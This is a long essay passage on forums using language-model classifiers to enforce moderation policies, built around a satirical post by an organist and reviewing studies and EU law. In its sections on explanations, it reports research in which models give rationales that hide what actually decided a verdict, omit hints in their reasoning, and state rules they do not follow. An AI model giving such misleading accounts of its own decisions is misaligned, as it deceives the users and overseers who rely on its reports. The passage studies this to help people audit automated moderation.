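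People and models didn't always shift in the same direction. Asking both questions together lowered people's use of the label "offensive" by 6 points and raised models' use of it by almost 3. A forum that tests new wording on its moderators won't learn from them how it will affect the model's verdicts.

### How much control the text gives

The word "demean" in the forum's rule requires more evaluation than most of the six criteria in Weng and colleagues' policy, so the rule's phrasing might influence verdicts more, but nobody has tested such a rule with certified rewrites. Large platforms also have far longer policies. Majumdar and colleagues count about 26,000 words in Meta's, and annotators would need a very long time to check rewrites of it.

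With those reservations, the policy's text gives the owners good control over how strict the model is in general. Most individual verdicts would be the same under another wording of the same rule. With small models, roughly 1 to 8 verdicts in 100 depend on phrasing that the owners never thought about, and with at least one large model hardly any do. The owners have the least control when they want a small, precise change, such as allowing one kind of joke. A model may respond to such an amendment too strongly, not at all, or on the wrong posts.

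Since a cosmetic edit can change verdicts, the policy's owners should rerun the classifier on a set of old posts after every edit, even to the layout. Palla and colleagues suggest recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it, as programmers do with code, though they worry that logging changes as small as a comma would be a burden.

Some developers try to keep wording out of the decision. In *Case as Judge* (2026), the software compares a new post with stored cases and takes a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. The owners change the policy by relabelling the cases. Somebody still has to judge the stored cases, and the software has to decide which ones a new post resembles. Majumdar and colleagues put past decisions into the prompt as examples, and found that the best version of this method worked about as well as written rules but cost roughly three times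 as much with the largest models.

The forum could also use several wordings at once. Suppose the model flags 100 posts a day, and the software rechecks each one under four other wordings that the owners consider equivalent before deleting any. If each wording independently reverses 4 percent of the verdicts, about 15 of the 100 posts will get at least one "does not violate" (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15). A moderator can read those in half an hour, at two minutes each. But if the model judges that the mock press release violates the rule under all five wordings, the owners know only that the verdict doesn't depend on their phrasing. The model may still apply "demean" more strictly than they do, whichever wording they use.

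## Whose standard applies where the policy runs out?

The forum's owners never decided whether people may mock their own congregation, so their policy doesn't settle whether the organist's press release is allowed. The model classifies it anyway, as readily as it would an open insult. It does the same with posts that "demean" fits only loosely. The model may also follow its training when the owners want something else. If they decide to allow contempt for believers and delete only threats, for example, the model may keep flagging contempt even though the new rule is clear.

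The provider's choices may then decide the case. That would matter little if all good models had much the same default standard, because the forum's owners could rely on it as they rely on a dictionary for the ordinary meaning of a word. It would also matter little if a written policy reliably overrode the default, because the owners could correct the default wherever they disagreed with it. If neither is true, the model decides some of the forum's cases by a standard that nobody at the forum chose or knows about.

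### Verdicts without a policy

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) told two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to act as content moderators and answer "REMOVE" or "ALLOW", but gave them no criteria. Llama removed 31 percent of 500 health claims, while Mistral removed 62 percent of the same claims. The models also judged 500 tweets, of which earlier annotators had labelled 150 as hate speech, 200 as offensive and 150 as neither. Llama removed 75 percent of the tweets and Mistral 83 percent. A site with no written policy on health claims would therefore delete twice as many with Mistral as with Llama.

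Larger systems differ too. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven of them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. They deliberately gave the systems no definition of hate speech. They generated 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, an insult and usually a call to exclude or harm the group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences about Christians, the averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.97.

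These scores aren't on a common scale. Mistral's service flags a sentence above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40, so different scores can lead to the same verdict. Fasching and Lelkes also generated friendly sentences, and for praise of Ku Klux Klan members the verdicts did differ. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 and OpenAI's gave 0.03. A forum could reasonably choose to treat praise for a hateful group as hate speech, or choose not to. If its policy is just "no hate speech", it gets whichever standard its supplier built in. The systems in this test are now old, and the invented sentences are cruder than real posts, so the size of the gaps may have changed.

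Models also disagree when given the same vague rule. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, took 56 rules from the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Five open models judged whether replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. The share was above 85 percent for two rules, one requiring a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and the other requiring it to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit".

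Those percentages sound worse than they are, because one dissenter out of five is enough to count. If each model independently departs from the usual answer with probability *p*, the chance of some disagreement is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − *p*⁵

This reaches 50 percent when *p* is 0.13. To reach 85 percent, *p* has to be about 0.32, so on the two worst rules each model would deviate roughly a third of the time. One likely reason is that most conversations have nothing to do with equality or the good of humanity. A model then has to decide whether a reply about spreadsheets breaks a rule by failing to mention equality, which the rule doesn't specify.

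He and colleagues also asked the models to read each rule narrowly, by its words, and then broadly, by its purpose. Where the two readings gave opposite verdicts, they checked which one matched the model's unguided verdict. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but most leaned towards the narrow one for a rule against toxicity and racism. So a model's default standard includes an answer to the dispute between Hart and Fuller, and that answer changes from rule to rule.

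### How much people disagree

People also disagree about vague categories. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. A codebook is a document that defines categories for people who label texts. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a codebook on politicians' credit-claiming. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The trained coders had evidently learned things from one another that were not in the codebook.

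These figures can't be compared directly with the model tests because the tasks and measures differ. But they suggest that an organization conveys much of its standard in training sessions, and a model given only the policy text lacks that part.

Human annotators also ask questions during training. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), by the political scientist Andrew Halterman and the computer scientist Katherine Keith, is about researchers who skip defining their categories. A human annotator labeling "protests" will ask whether a rally in support of the president counts. Halterman and Keith point out that a model can apply a category nobody has defined without flagging the gap, as ChatGPT did with "DEI" in the grants case. They also argue that more accurate models won't solve this, because when the codebook is incomplete, higher accuracy reduces the random variation in the labels but not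 the bias.

### Definitions and the names of categories

If the owners do write a full definition, the model still has to use it. In an earlier study, Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested small open models on three codebooks, covering protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and the manifestos of political parties. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the true cases it finds):

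F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the full codebook in the prompt, the best scores were 0.65 for protests, 0.57 for violence and 0.21 for manifestos, where the models had to choose among up to 142 categories.

Further tests examined why the scores were low. Halterman and Keith added a note that a category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", and added a line about supporting elephants to the documents. A model that followed the codebook would reject the category only when both additions were present. The models did poorly on this test, and they also did worse when the researchers replaced the categories' names with neutral labels or swapped the names. In one comparison, Mistral-7B scored higher with only the names than with the names and definitions. It also put a sentence about school funding under support for welfare, although the codebook explicitly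 excluded education from that category.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the swapping test in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, using the same three codebooks. They moved every definition to a different name, so the definition of a riot might appear under "assassination". Mistral-7B labelled 11 percent of the protest reports, 13 percent of the violence reports and 3 percent of the manifesto sentences according to the new definitions. It labelled 56, 21 and 30 percent, respectively, according to the original categories. In a smaller test, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B applied the new definitions to about a quarter of the protest and violence reports and to none of the manifesto sentences.

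This test is harsh, because no forum will define threats under the heading "spam", and a person given such a codebook might think it was a mistake. But milder mismatches are common. A forum may use "hate speech" for something much narrower than most people mean by it, and the results suggest that a model may then apply the usual meaning. The forum's owners can't simply switch to a neutral name like "category 4", because the models in Halterman and Keith's study performed worse without informative names.

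Training on labelled cases has a similar weakness. In Halterman and Keith's study, such training raised Mistral's F1 on the violence codebook from 0.53 to 0.82. But when Mishra and colleagues trained two models this way and then swapped the definitions, both models kept to the original categories 5 to 29 percentage points more often than they had before training. They followed the new definitions barely more often, and sometimes less often. A high score on old cases may therefore show only that the model has learned the old standard.

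Definitions do affect how models classify posts when they keep their own names. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on posts that people had labelled for toxicity, hate or offensiveness, sometimes replacing one dataset's definition with another's. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group's race, religion or similar trait, lowered the share of flagged posts by 7 to 12 points, and broad ones raised it by up to 13.

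Individual verdicts were harder to correct. Casanova and colleagues first gave the models only the name of the category and counted verdicts that differed from the human labels as errors. Definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts corrected just 34.8 percent of these errors, and 20.8 percent of those in which a model had reported more than 90 percent confidence. The datasets' own definitions raised average accuracy only from 80.3 to 82.0 percent. One borrowed definition raised it to 82.6 percent, so some of the remaining errors may be the annotators' fault.

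### Instructions that contradict the default

Barreto and colleagues tested what happens when a policy conflicts with a model's own verdicts. They recorded the verdicts that Llama and Mistral gave without a policy, then wrote one policy more permissive than those verdicts and one more restrictive. For tweets, the permissive policy removed only posts that explicitly dehumanize people for traits such as race or religion, while the restrictive one removed anything offensive or disrespectful, "regardless of intent". For health claims, the permissive policy removed only those that contradict established science, while the restrictive one removed everything without clear mainstream support.

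They then counted how often each model changed a verdict. Under the permissive policies, the models changed between 50.9 and 80.0 percent of their earlier removals. Under the restrictive policies, they changed their verdicts on between 10.2 and 67.4 percent of the posts and claims they had earlier allowed. Barreto and colleagues call the failure to change the other verdicts "alignment inertia", and treat this as a sign that training made the models less responsive to the platform's instructions.

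The figures overstate the resistance. Barreto and colleagues counted every earlier removal as a conflict with the permissive policy and every earlier "ALLOW" as a conflict with the restrictive one, so the two counts always add up to all 500 cases. But the permissive policy for tweets still forbids hate speech, and the restrictive one still allows harmless posts. A model that kept removing hate speech was right by the researchers' own key, but they counted it as resisting.

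The published percentages for each kind of tweet make it possible to work out the number of cases for Llama:

| Kind of tweet | Removed without a policy | Of these, allowed under the permissive policy | Allowed without a policy | Of these, removed under the restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 146 | 34 | 4 | 3 |
| Offensive | 176 | 118 | 24 | 21 |
| Neither | 51 | 38 | 99 | 37 |
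| All | 373 | 190 | 127 | 61 |

Under the permissive policy, Llama should have changed its verdicts on the 227 tweets that weren't hate speech. It changed 156 of those verdicts, or 69 percent, but the published rate is 51 percent. Under the restrictive policy, it should have changed 28 verdicts and changed 24 of them, or 86 percent, but the published rate is 48 percent.

The same table shows a different kind of failure, in which Llama allowed 34 hateful tweets that both policies forbid and removed 37 harmless ones that both allow. The published rates count these mistakes as successes. The failure is clearer with the health claims. Under the permissive policy, Llama allowed 61 percent of the false claims it had previously removed, and Mistral allowed 64 percent, although the policy required them to keep removing claims that contradict the scientific consensus. Not every false claim contradicts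 a consensus, but many surely do. The models seem to have treated a specific permission as a general instruction to be more lenient.

Even after the correction, one model still responded little to a stricter policy. When told to remove any health claim without clear mainstream support, and to remove it "when in doubt", Llama still allowed about 83 percent of the false claims it had allowed before, compared with 17 percent for Mistral. A platform that switched to the strict policy while using Llama would barely enforce it, and no one could tell this from reading the policy.

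The correction also suggests that the researchers' retraining worked for the restrictive policy. After they trained Llama on 1,500 tweets labelled according to that policy, the rate at which it changed its verdicts fell from 48 to 21 percent, which they present as a paradox. Most of the fall came from the 99 harmless tweets, of which Llama now removed about 5, compared with 37 when the policy was only in the prompt. It still removed most of the hateful and offensive tweets.

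The wider literature is just as mixed. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers on standing instructions, which developers and deployers write to govern all of a model's conversations. They sorted each paper's claims about the instructions' effects into supportive and critical ones. Some researchers found that stating values explicitly reduces unsafe outputs, or that deployers can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Others found that models follow built-in values such as helpfulness more reliably than values a user defines. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control", because officials in the United States and the European Union have begun to treat these instructions as something they can inspect and regulate. The review shows that an organization can't assume its instructions work merely because it wrote them, but it collects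 claims and does not pool measurements, so it can't show how often instructions fail.

### Worked examples and precedents

The owners can try to fill the gaps in advance, for example by telling the model how to read the policy. He et al. gave their five models twelve methods of interpretation adapted from those that American judges use, such as reading a general term in its full sense. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no method. The forum could similarly instruct the model to apply the ban only to what its words clearly cover. Different models would then probably agree more often. But the owners would have to choose the method themselves, and a narrow reading might protect polite contempt that they want to delete.

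Worked examples influence the model's labels more than definitions do. When Mishra and colleagues moved every definition to a new name but left the example documents with their old labels, Mistral's F1 against the new definitions was about 0.02. It rose to between 0.49 and 0.70 when they relabelled the examples to match. To improve results, the examples have to resemble the case at hand. In ordinary use, the most similar examples raised Mistral's F1 on the violence codebook from 0.55 to 0.77, while randomly chosen examples made results worse on all three codebooks.

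Much of this benefit does not come from the model's understanding. On two of the codebooks, copying the most common label among the most similar examples, without a language model, gave 74 to 93 percent of the improvement. This helps the owners if they labelled the examples themselves, because the verdicts then extend their own decisions. But if they rewrite the policy and leave last year's examples in the prompt, the model is likely to follow the examples rather than the new policy.

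A precedent library takes the idea further by deciding new cases through a vote of stored ones, as in *Case as Judge*. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built one for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, to judge posts that set men and women against each other. Software summarizes each post, quotes the riskiest passages, and finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. The study also tested what happens when the policy changes.

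The platform's experts added four exemptions, including ones for posts that only express heartache or only explain the law. These changed the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in the test collection. Once the library had the new labels, average precision was 82.9 percent, down from 84.6 before the change, and average recall was 82.8 percent, down from 83.9. The precision of a model trained on labelled posts fell from 77 to 65 percent. A model that had only the policy in its prompt averaged about 50 percent before the change and 46 after.

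People did most of the work behind this result. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases needed new labels. Relabelling them at 30 seconds each would take 67 hours, after someone had found them. Twenty expert moderators labelled the collection, and they had to label again whenever a double-blind check of a sample found agreement of 95 percent or less. The forum could not do this much labelling. With only 1,000 stored cases, the system's F1 fell from 84 to 64 percent. It also did much worse when one label was much more common in the library than the others, as "does not violate" would be on most forums.

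Unlike policy-as-prompt, the library system gives no verdict when none of the retrieved cases is similar enough to a new post, and sends the post to a person instead. This catches some of the cases on which the system's owners have never taken a position, but only if the similarity measure picks up what is new. The organist's press release may read much like fifty stored sneers at churchgoers. If the summary leaves out that she belongs to the congregation, the system will use those fifty cases to decide that her post should be deleted, and nobody will learn that it raised a new question. The software that measures similarity can thus bring back a default standard.

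### What untested silence does to authorship

If the owners left "demean" vague on purpose, to leave the decision to the model, they need to know roughly how it will judge. Llama and Mistral gave very different judgments on the same health claims. Owners who picked one because it was cheaper would also have picked its standard, without knowing what that standard was.

They can find out, though the model's reported confidence won't show them which cases to check. In the tests by Casanova and colleagues, average reported confidence stayed between 85 and 91 percent whether the definition fitted the task or came from a different one, so it didn't show whether the instructions covered the case. Asking a model to explain in its own words what "toxic" means, and comparing the answer with the intended definition, helped somewhat more. Models whose answers matched more closely tended to be more accurate,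 with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. That accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in accuracy, so the comparison can help people choose a model but can't replace reading its verdicts.

Disagreement between models is a better guide to gaps in the policy. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses it to choose which cases experts review when they revise a codebook. The forum's owners could do the same with old posts on which a second model gives a different verdict. They would decide each post without seeing either verdict, then turn their decisions into new sentences or examples for the prompt. They should also review some posts on which the models agree, in case both have learned the same default.

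Running the model without any policy would show whether the policy changes its decisions, which comparing models can't. If the owners allow contempt for believers, they should check whether the model, when given the policy, leaves up the contemptuous posts it deletes without one. They should separately check that it still deletes the threats. Mixing the two groups would repeat the mistake in *Alignment Inertia*, because a model that rightly keeps deleting threats would seem to ignore the policy, and one that wrongly leaves them up would seem to follow it.

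After such a test, the owners may decide that the model's default suits them. They might agree, for example, with how it spares people who tease their own congregation, and leave the policy as it is. The standard came from the provider, but they now know it and would defend it, so they have as good a claim to it as the town council has to a building code it studied before adopting. Owners who have never tested such posts may be getting the same verdicts. They can tell the organist that the forum deletes posts that demean people, but not whether they consider a churchgoer's joke about her own church demeaning.

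## Can the organization explain each verdict?

If the organist asks why the forum deleted her press release, the forum can give her the explanation that the model returned with its verdict, which is that the line about the queue portrays churchgoers as people who accept anything without reading it. That explanation is clear and fits the rule, but it might have been just as clear if something else, such as the word "sin", had decided the verdict.

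To answer for a verdict, the forum has to give reasons for it, and on the strictest accounts those reasons must reflect the forum's own judgment. A language model writes a fluent rationale whether or not it describes what produced the verdict, so the forum needs to know how it can honestly use that rationale.

### Causes, justifications and endorsed reasons

The cause of a verdict is whatever led the model to return it, including any detail of the post or prompt that, if different, would have changed the label. A justification is an argument that the verdict is right under the policy. It becomes the forum's endorsed reason when somebody who can speak for the forum has considered and accepted it.

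Suppose the forum's software adds the age of the author's account to every prompt, and the organist joined three days ago. The model might have allowed the same joke from a ten-year member. Nobody has tested this, so nobody knows whether the account's age affected the verdict. The model's rationale is that the people in the queue are believers, the joke suggests they are gullible, and the forum bans posts that demean people for their religion. A moderator can still check that argument against the post and the rule, and it can be sound whether or not the account's age played a part.

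*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split in arithmetic. Researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 found that it relied partly on something like a memorized table of sums for numbers of about that size. When they asked how it got the answer, its explanation described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a valid way to prove that the answer is 95 but not how the model computed it.

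A rule about contempt often supports arguments for opposite verdicts. Majumdar and colleagues had two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, label Bluesky posts and quote the parts of the policy that supported each label. When the labels differed, the models tended to quote different rules. If Gemma labelled a post "rude" and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. Gemma labelled a crude post about Christ "intolerance" because it targeted Christians, while Qwen labelled it "rude" because of the language. Two of the researchers then judged which model had better support in the policy. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

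So the forum could probably get a respectable justification for either verdict on the press release. If the head of moderation reads the rationale and still finds the joke affectionate, the forum would be defending the deletion with a justification it doesn't believe.

### Rationales that leave out the cause

Models write text in order, so a rationale that comes after the label can't have produced the label. Justin Fox's prompt for the humanities grants asked for "Yes" or "No" first, so ChatGPT's explanations came too late to affect its answers.

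Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested what such explanations omit. They showed six models pairs of texts and asked each model to choose the better text and briefly explain why. They attached invented labels, for example that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the labels and asked again without changing the texts.

Swapping the dates in 100 pairs of stories changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story by 71 percentage points, so at least 71 of its verdicts flipped. None of its reasons mentioned the dates. Across all models and labels, the average shift was about 18 points for factual explanations and 23 for stories, but the models' reasons mentioned the label in only 10 percent of the factual cases and 2 percent of the stories. The story results are worse, and they are more relevant to the forum because judging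 satire is more like judging a story than checking a fact.

The opposite mismatch also occurred. On the factual texts, Qwen3 mentioned the authors' supposed ethnicity in 46 percent of its reasons, but swapping those labels moved its choices by only 3 points. Readers of these reasons might have suspected a racial bias that hardly showed in the verdicts. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for persuasive reasons that cite features with no causal role, and recommends a similar test.

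Many newer models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. That text can influence the verdict, so it might be a better guide to the cause. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether the reasoning would reveal what changed an answer, using 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without help and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer, such as that a Stanford professor favoured it. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By type of hint, it was 78 percent for hints about the grading system and 36 percent for hints that the model had given the same answer before.

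These figures depend on how the cases are classified. A second method gave 82.6 percent overall, which still means the reasoning left out a known cause about one time in six.

Final answers were much less informative than the reasoning. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning and 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models that OpenAI adapted to make gpt-oss-safeguard, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. The answers may instead omit the hint because the prompt asked for exactly one option, and a short answer leaves out most things. Either way, a forum that sends authors only the final rationale may be withholding the more informative text.

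A model can also give reasoning that has no effect on its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts reasoning as necessary only if changing it changes the answer. If the forum runs the model itself, it could edit the reasoning to describe the queue as affectionate and let the model continue from there. If the verdict is still "violates", the argument about the queue probably didn't affect it.

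### Stated rules and actual behaviour

The owners might prefer to ask the model in advance how it understands the rule. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested how well such general statements predict behaviour. Mittal asked four models about their safety policies on 45 kinds of request, including when they refuse and whether they make exceptions. A language model sorted the answers into types of rule. Mittal then sent the models harmful and harmless requests, without reminding them of their stated policies, and compared their behaviour with those policies. The audit covers 47,496 observations.

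| Model | Kinds of request it would always refuse, by its stated rule | Kinds with no usable rule | Average match between rule and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0 | 24.5% |
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 80.0% |

DeepSeek's stated rule was to refuse all requests for religious proselytizing, but it complied with all ten, including one for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The reasoning model o4-mini followed its stated rules most often, but its score excludes 13 kinds of request for which it gave no rule clear enough to test.

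The method probably exaggerates the mismatch. Asking about a "safety policy" on proselytizing implies that the subject is dangerous, which encourages a stricter answer. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the models under test, also did the sorting, though GPT-4o agreed with 87 percent of its classifications. Refusing a request is also a different task from classifying a post. But the results are still a good reason not to treat a model's definition of "demean" as a description of how it will apply the word.

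### Evidence that explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, present the best evidence on the other side. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave in similar cases. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whom a self-driving car should hit, and collected the answers and explanations. Five predictor models then guessed each model's answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the share of correct guesses, the gain is

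*G* = (*A*with − *A*without) / (1 − *A*without)

For example, if the predictors are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 percent. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. So the explanations seem to carry some information about the model's criteria that an outsider can't easily reconstruct.

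But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle was a good justification for the first choice, but it can't have been the reason for it.

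The forum could run the same kind of check when it tests the model on edited posts, by having moderators predict the new verdicts with and without seeing the rationales. If the rationales don't improve the predictions, the forum shouldn't present them to authors as accounts of how the model decided.

### Extracting a rule from the verdicts

The owners can also infer the model's standard from its verdicts. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this and applies it to two models that screen text for harm, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. For each text, a separate language model suggests concepts that favour each possible verdict. A statistical method called LIME estimates which words influenced the verdict by removing words and measuring how the verdict changes. The software keeps only the concepts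 that those words support.

In one example, a model wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. According to the extracted explanation, the model flagged it because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context". The software then merges similar concepts from many texts into general rules and tests these rules by using them to predict the model's verdicts.

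Across seven collections of texts, the rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 71 to 98 percent of verdicts and with LlamaGuard on 57 to 97 percent. Some of the highest figures come from collections of harmful requests, where a rule that flagged everything would do about as well. On the four collections that were more mixed, agreement was 71 to 84 percent for Granite Guardian and 57 to 73 percent for LlamaGuard.

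People also found the rules hard to use. Gajcin and colleagues asked 18 co-workers to predict a model's verdicts on ten texts. Those who had the new rules were right 60 percent of the time, and those who had rules from an older method were right 58 percent, which is not a significant difference. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

Suppose the method produces a rule saying that the forum's model flags posts because they mock members of a religion, even when the context is humorous. The forum's owners can't conclude that this is why the model flagged the organist's post, since the rule may fail to predict a quarter of the verdicts. But they can consider whether they want such a rule. If they would rather let people joke about their own congregation, they know which exception to write and what kind of post to test it on.

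### What European law requires

Under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a service that removes a post or suspends an account for breaking its rules must send the user a statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. The statement must identify the rule, explain why the post breaks it, give the facts and circumstances behind the decision, and disclose any use of automated means. It must also be specific enough for the user to contest the decision. The requirement doesn't cover deceptive high-volume commercial content, so the forum probably doesn't have to send a statement to the person who posted 400 advertisements for counterfeit watches.

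A model's rationale can supply much of the statement sent to the user, because the explanation of why a post breaks the rule is a justification. The facts behind the decision are closer to its cause. If the age of the organist's account tipped the verdict, a statement that omits it is arguably incomplete, though no reader could tell. Because the statement must go out so early, a platform that deletes posts automatically will often send users an explanation that no person has read.

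Article 20 requires platforms to run a free system for user complaints and to reverse decisions that prove unfounded. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". It is less clear how closely staff must examine each complaint. Small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and at most 10 million euros in turnover, are generally exempt from Article 20 but not from Article 17. A forum with three owners may therefore have to explain a deletion without having to reconsider it.

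Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to significant, solely automated decisions. It covers fewer verdicts than the Digital Services Act but provides stronger rights. If a company relies on a contract or consent to make such a decision, the person affected can demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the outcome. Deleting one joke is probably not significant enough, but closing the trader's account may be.

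In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice largely stopped organizations from avoiding Article 22 by having one company's software produce a score and another company make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, and the person then couldn't get one from a bank. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say it had decided nothing, while the lender usually wouldn't know how the score was produced. By similar reasoning, a model's label could be the decision if a reviewer closes accounts almost every time the label is "violates".

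In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a customer who couldn't get a mobile phone contract, the Court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing only a formula doesn't meet this requirement, but telling someone how different data would have changed the result may be enough. That kind of explanation identifies a cause of the result, and the forum could provide one by running the trader's posts again with the age of her account changed.

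In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR, as part of a package that Rijo (2026) covers in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The amendment would let companies use fully automated decisions for a contract even if a person could have made them. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their position in October 2026 and were about to start negotiating the final text, so the proposal was not yet law.

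### Human reasons are often rationalizations too

Human moderators don't always know why they reached a verdict either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned the position, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers asked. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had people rate moral statements on a form, then secretly reversed two of the statements. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

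A model's rationale may not describe what caused its verdict, but few moderators know what caused theirs, so it would be unfair to dismiss the rationale for that alone. But a moderator who gives a reason also commits herself to applying it in similar cases. If she tells the organist that the line about the queue is contemptuous, the organist can point to a similar joke that she left up last week. She then has to delete that joke, explain the difference or restore the press release. The model has no such commitment, and its next verdict needn't take account of the last one. Somebody at the forum can adopt the model's rationale and accept the commitment, but then that person is giving the reason.

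The forum can test what caused a model's verdict more easily than what caused a moderator's. If the organist suspects that her account's age or her sex counted against her, the forum can run the post through the model again with that detail changed, which it can't do with a moderator. The forum should run such tests, because a verdict can be justified under the rule and still have an unfair cause. If a model applies the rule strictly to Catholics' jokes and leniently to everyone else's, the result is unfair to Catholics even if every deletion fits the rule.

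### When the forum can adopt a rationale

The forum can adopt the model's rationale without knowing exactly what caused the verdict, but only if someone with the authority to reverse the verdict would stand by the rationale. A press officer who can't restore the post can repeat that it was contemptuous, but she would have to defend the deletion whatever she thought of the joke.

A model can write plausible rationales for opposite verdicts, so to stand by a rationale, the head of moderation has to be willing to apply the same reason to the next post. If she accepts that the line about the queue should be deleted because it is contemptuous, she should also be willing to delete it when a popular member of ten years writes it. If she isn't, she is relying on some other reason, and she should either defend that reason openly or restore the post.

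For verdicts that nobody has read, the owners can only estimate how often they would accept the rationale. Suppose they read a random sample of 200 deleted posts with their rationales and reject 30 of the rationales, including some for deletions they would defend on other grounds. Then about 15 percent of the forum's notices give authors a reason the owners would reject. The notices would be more honest if they presented the rationale as the software's and named a person who can restore the post. If that person rejects the rationale but still thinks the press release should stay down, she should give the organist the reason she does accept.

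## Do the people who delegate and review still exercise judgment?

If the forum's notice tells the organist that the head of moderation can restore her press release, the head of moderation has to read the release and make up her own mind. She might instead glance at the label, find the rationale reasonable and go on to the next complaint. All four views rely on people, whether to choose and test the model, answer for its use or judge the posts. Experiments on delegation, blame and advice give some idea of how people behave in these roles, though few involve a value judgment like the forum's.

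### What people ask a machine to do

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use machines to do things they would not do themselves. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported the results. They earned one US cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six, so they could earn more by lying.

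In the first experiment, some of the 597 participants reported their own die rolls, and the others handed the reporting to a machine. One group wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". Another group chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. The last group set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 95 percent of the people who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with about 75 percent of those who wrote rules, 50 percent of those who chose example data and 15 percent of those who set the dial. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they behaved much like the people who delegated in the first experiment.

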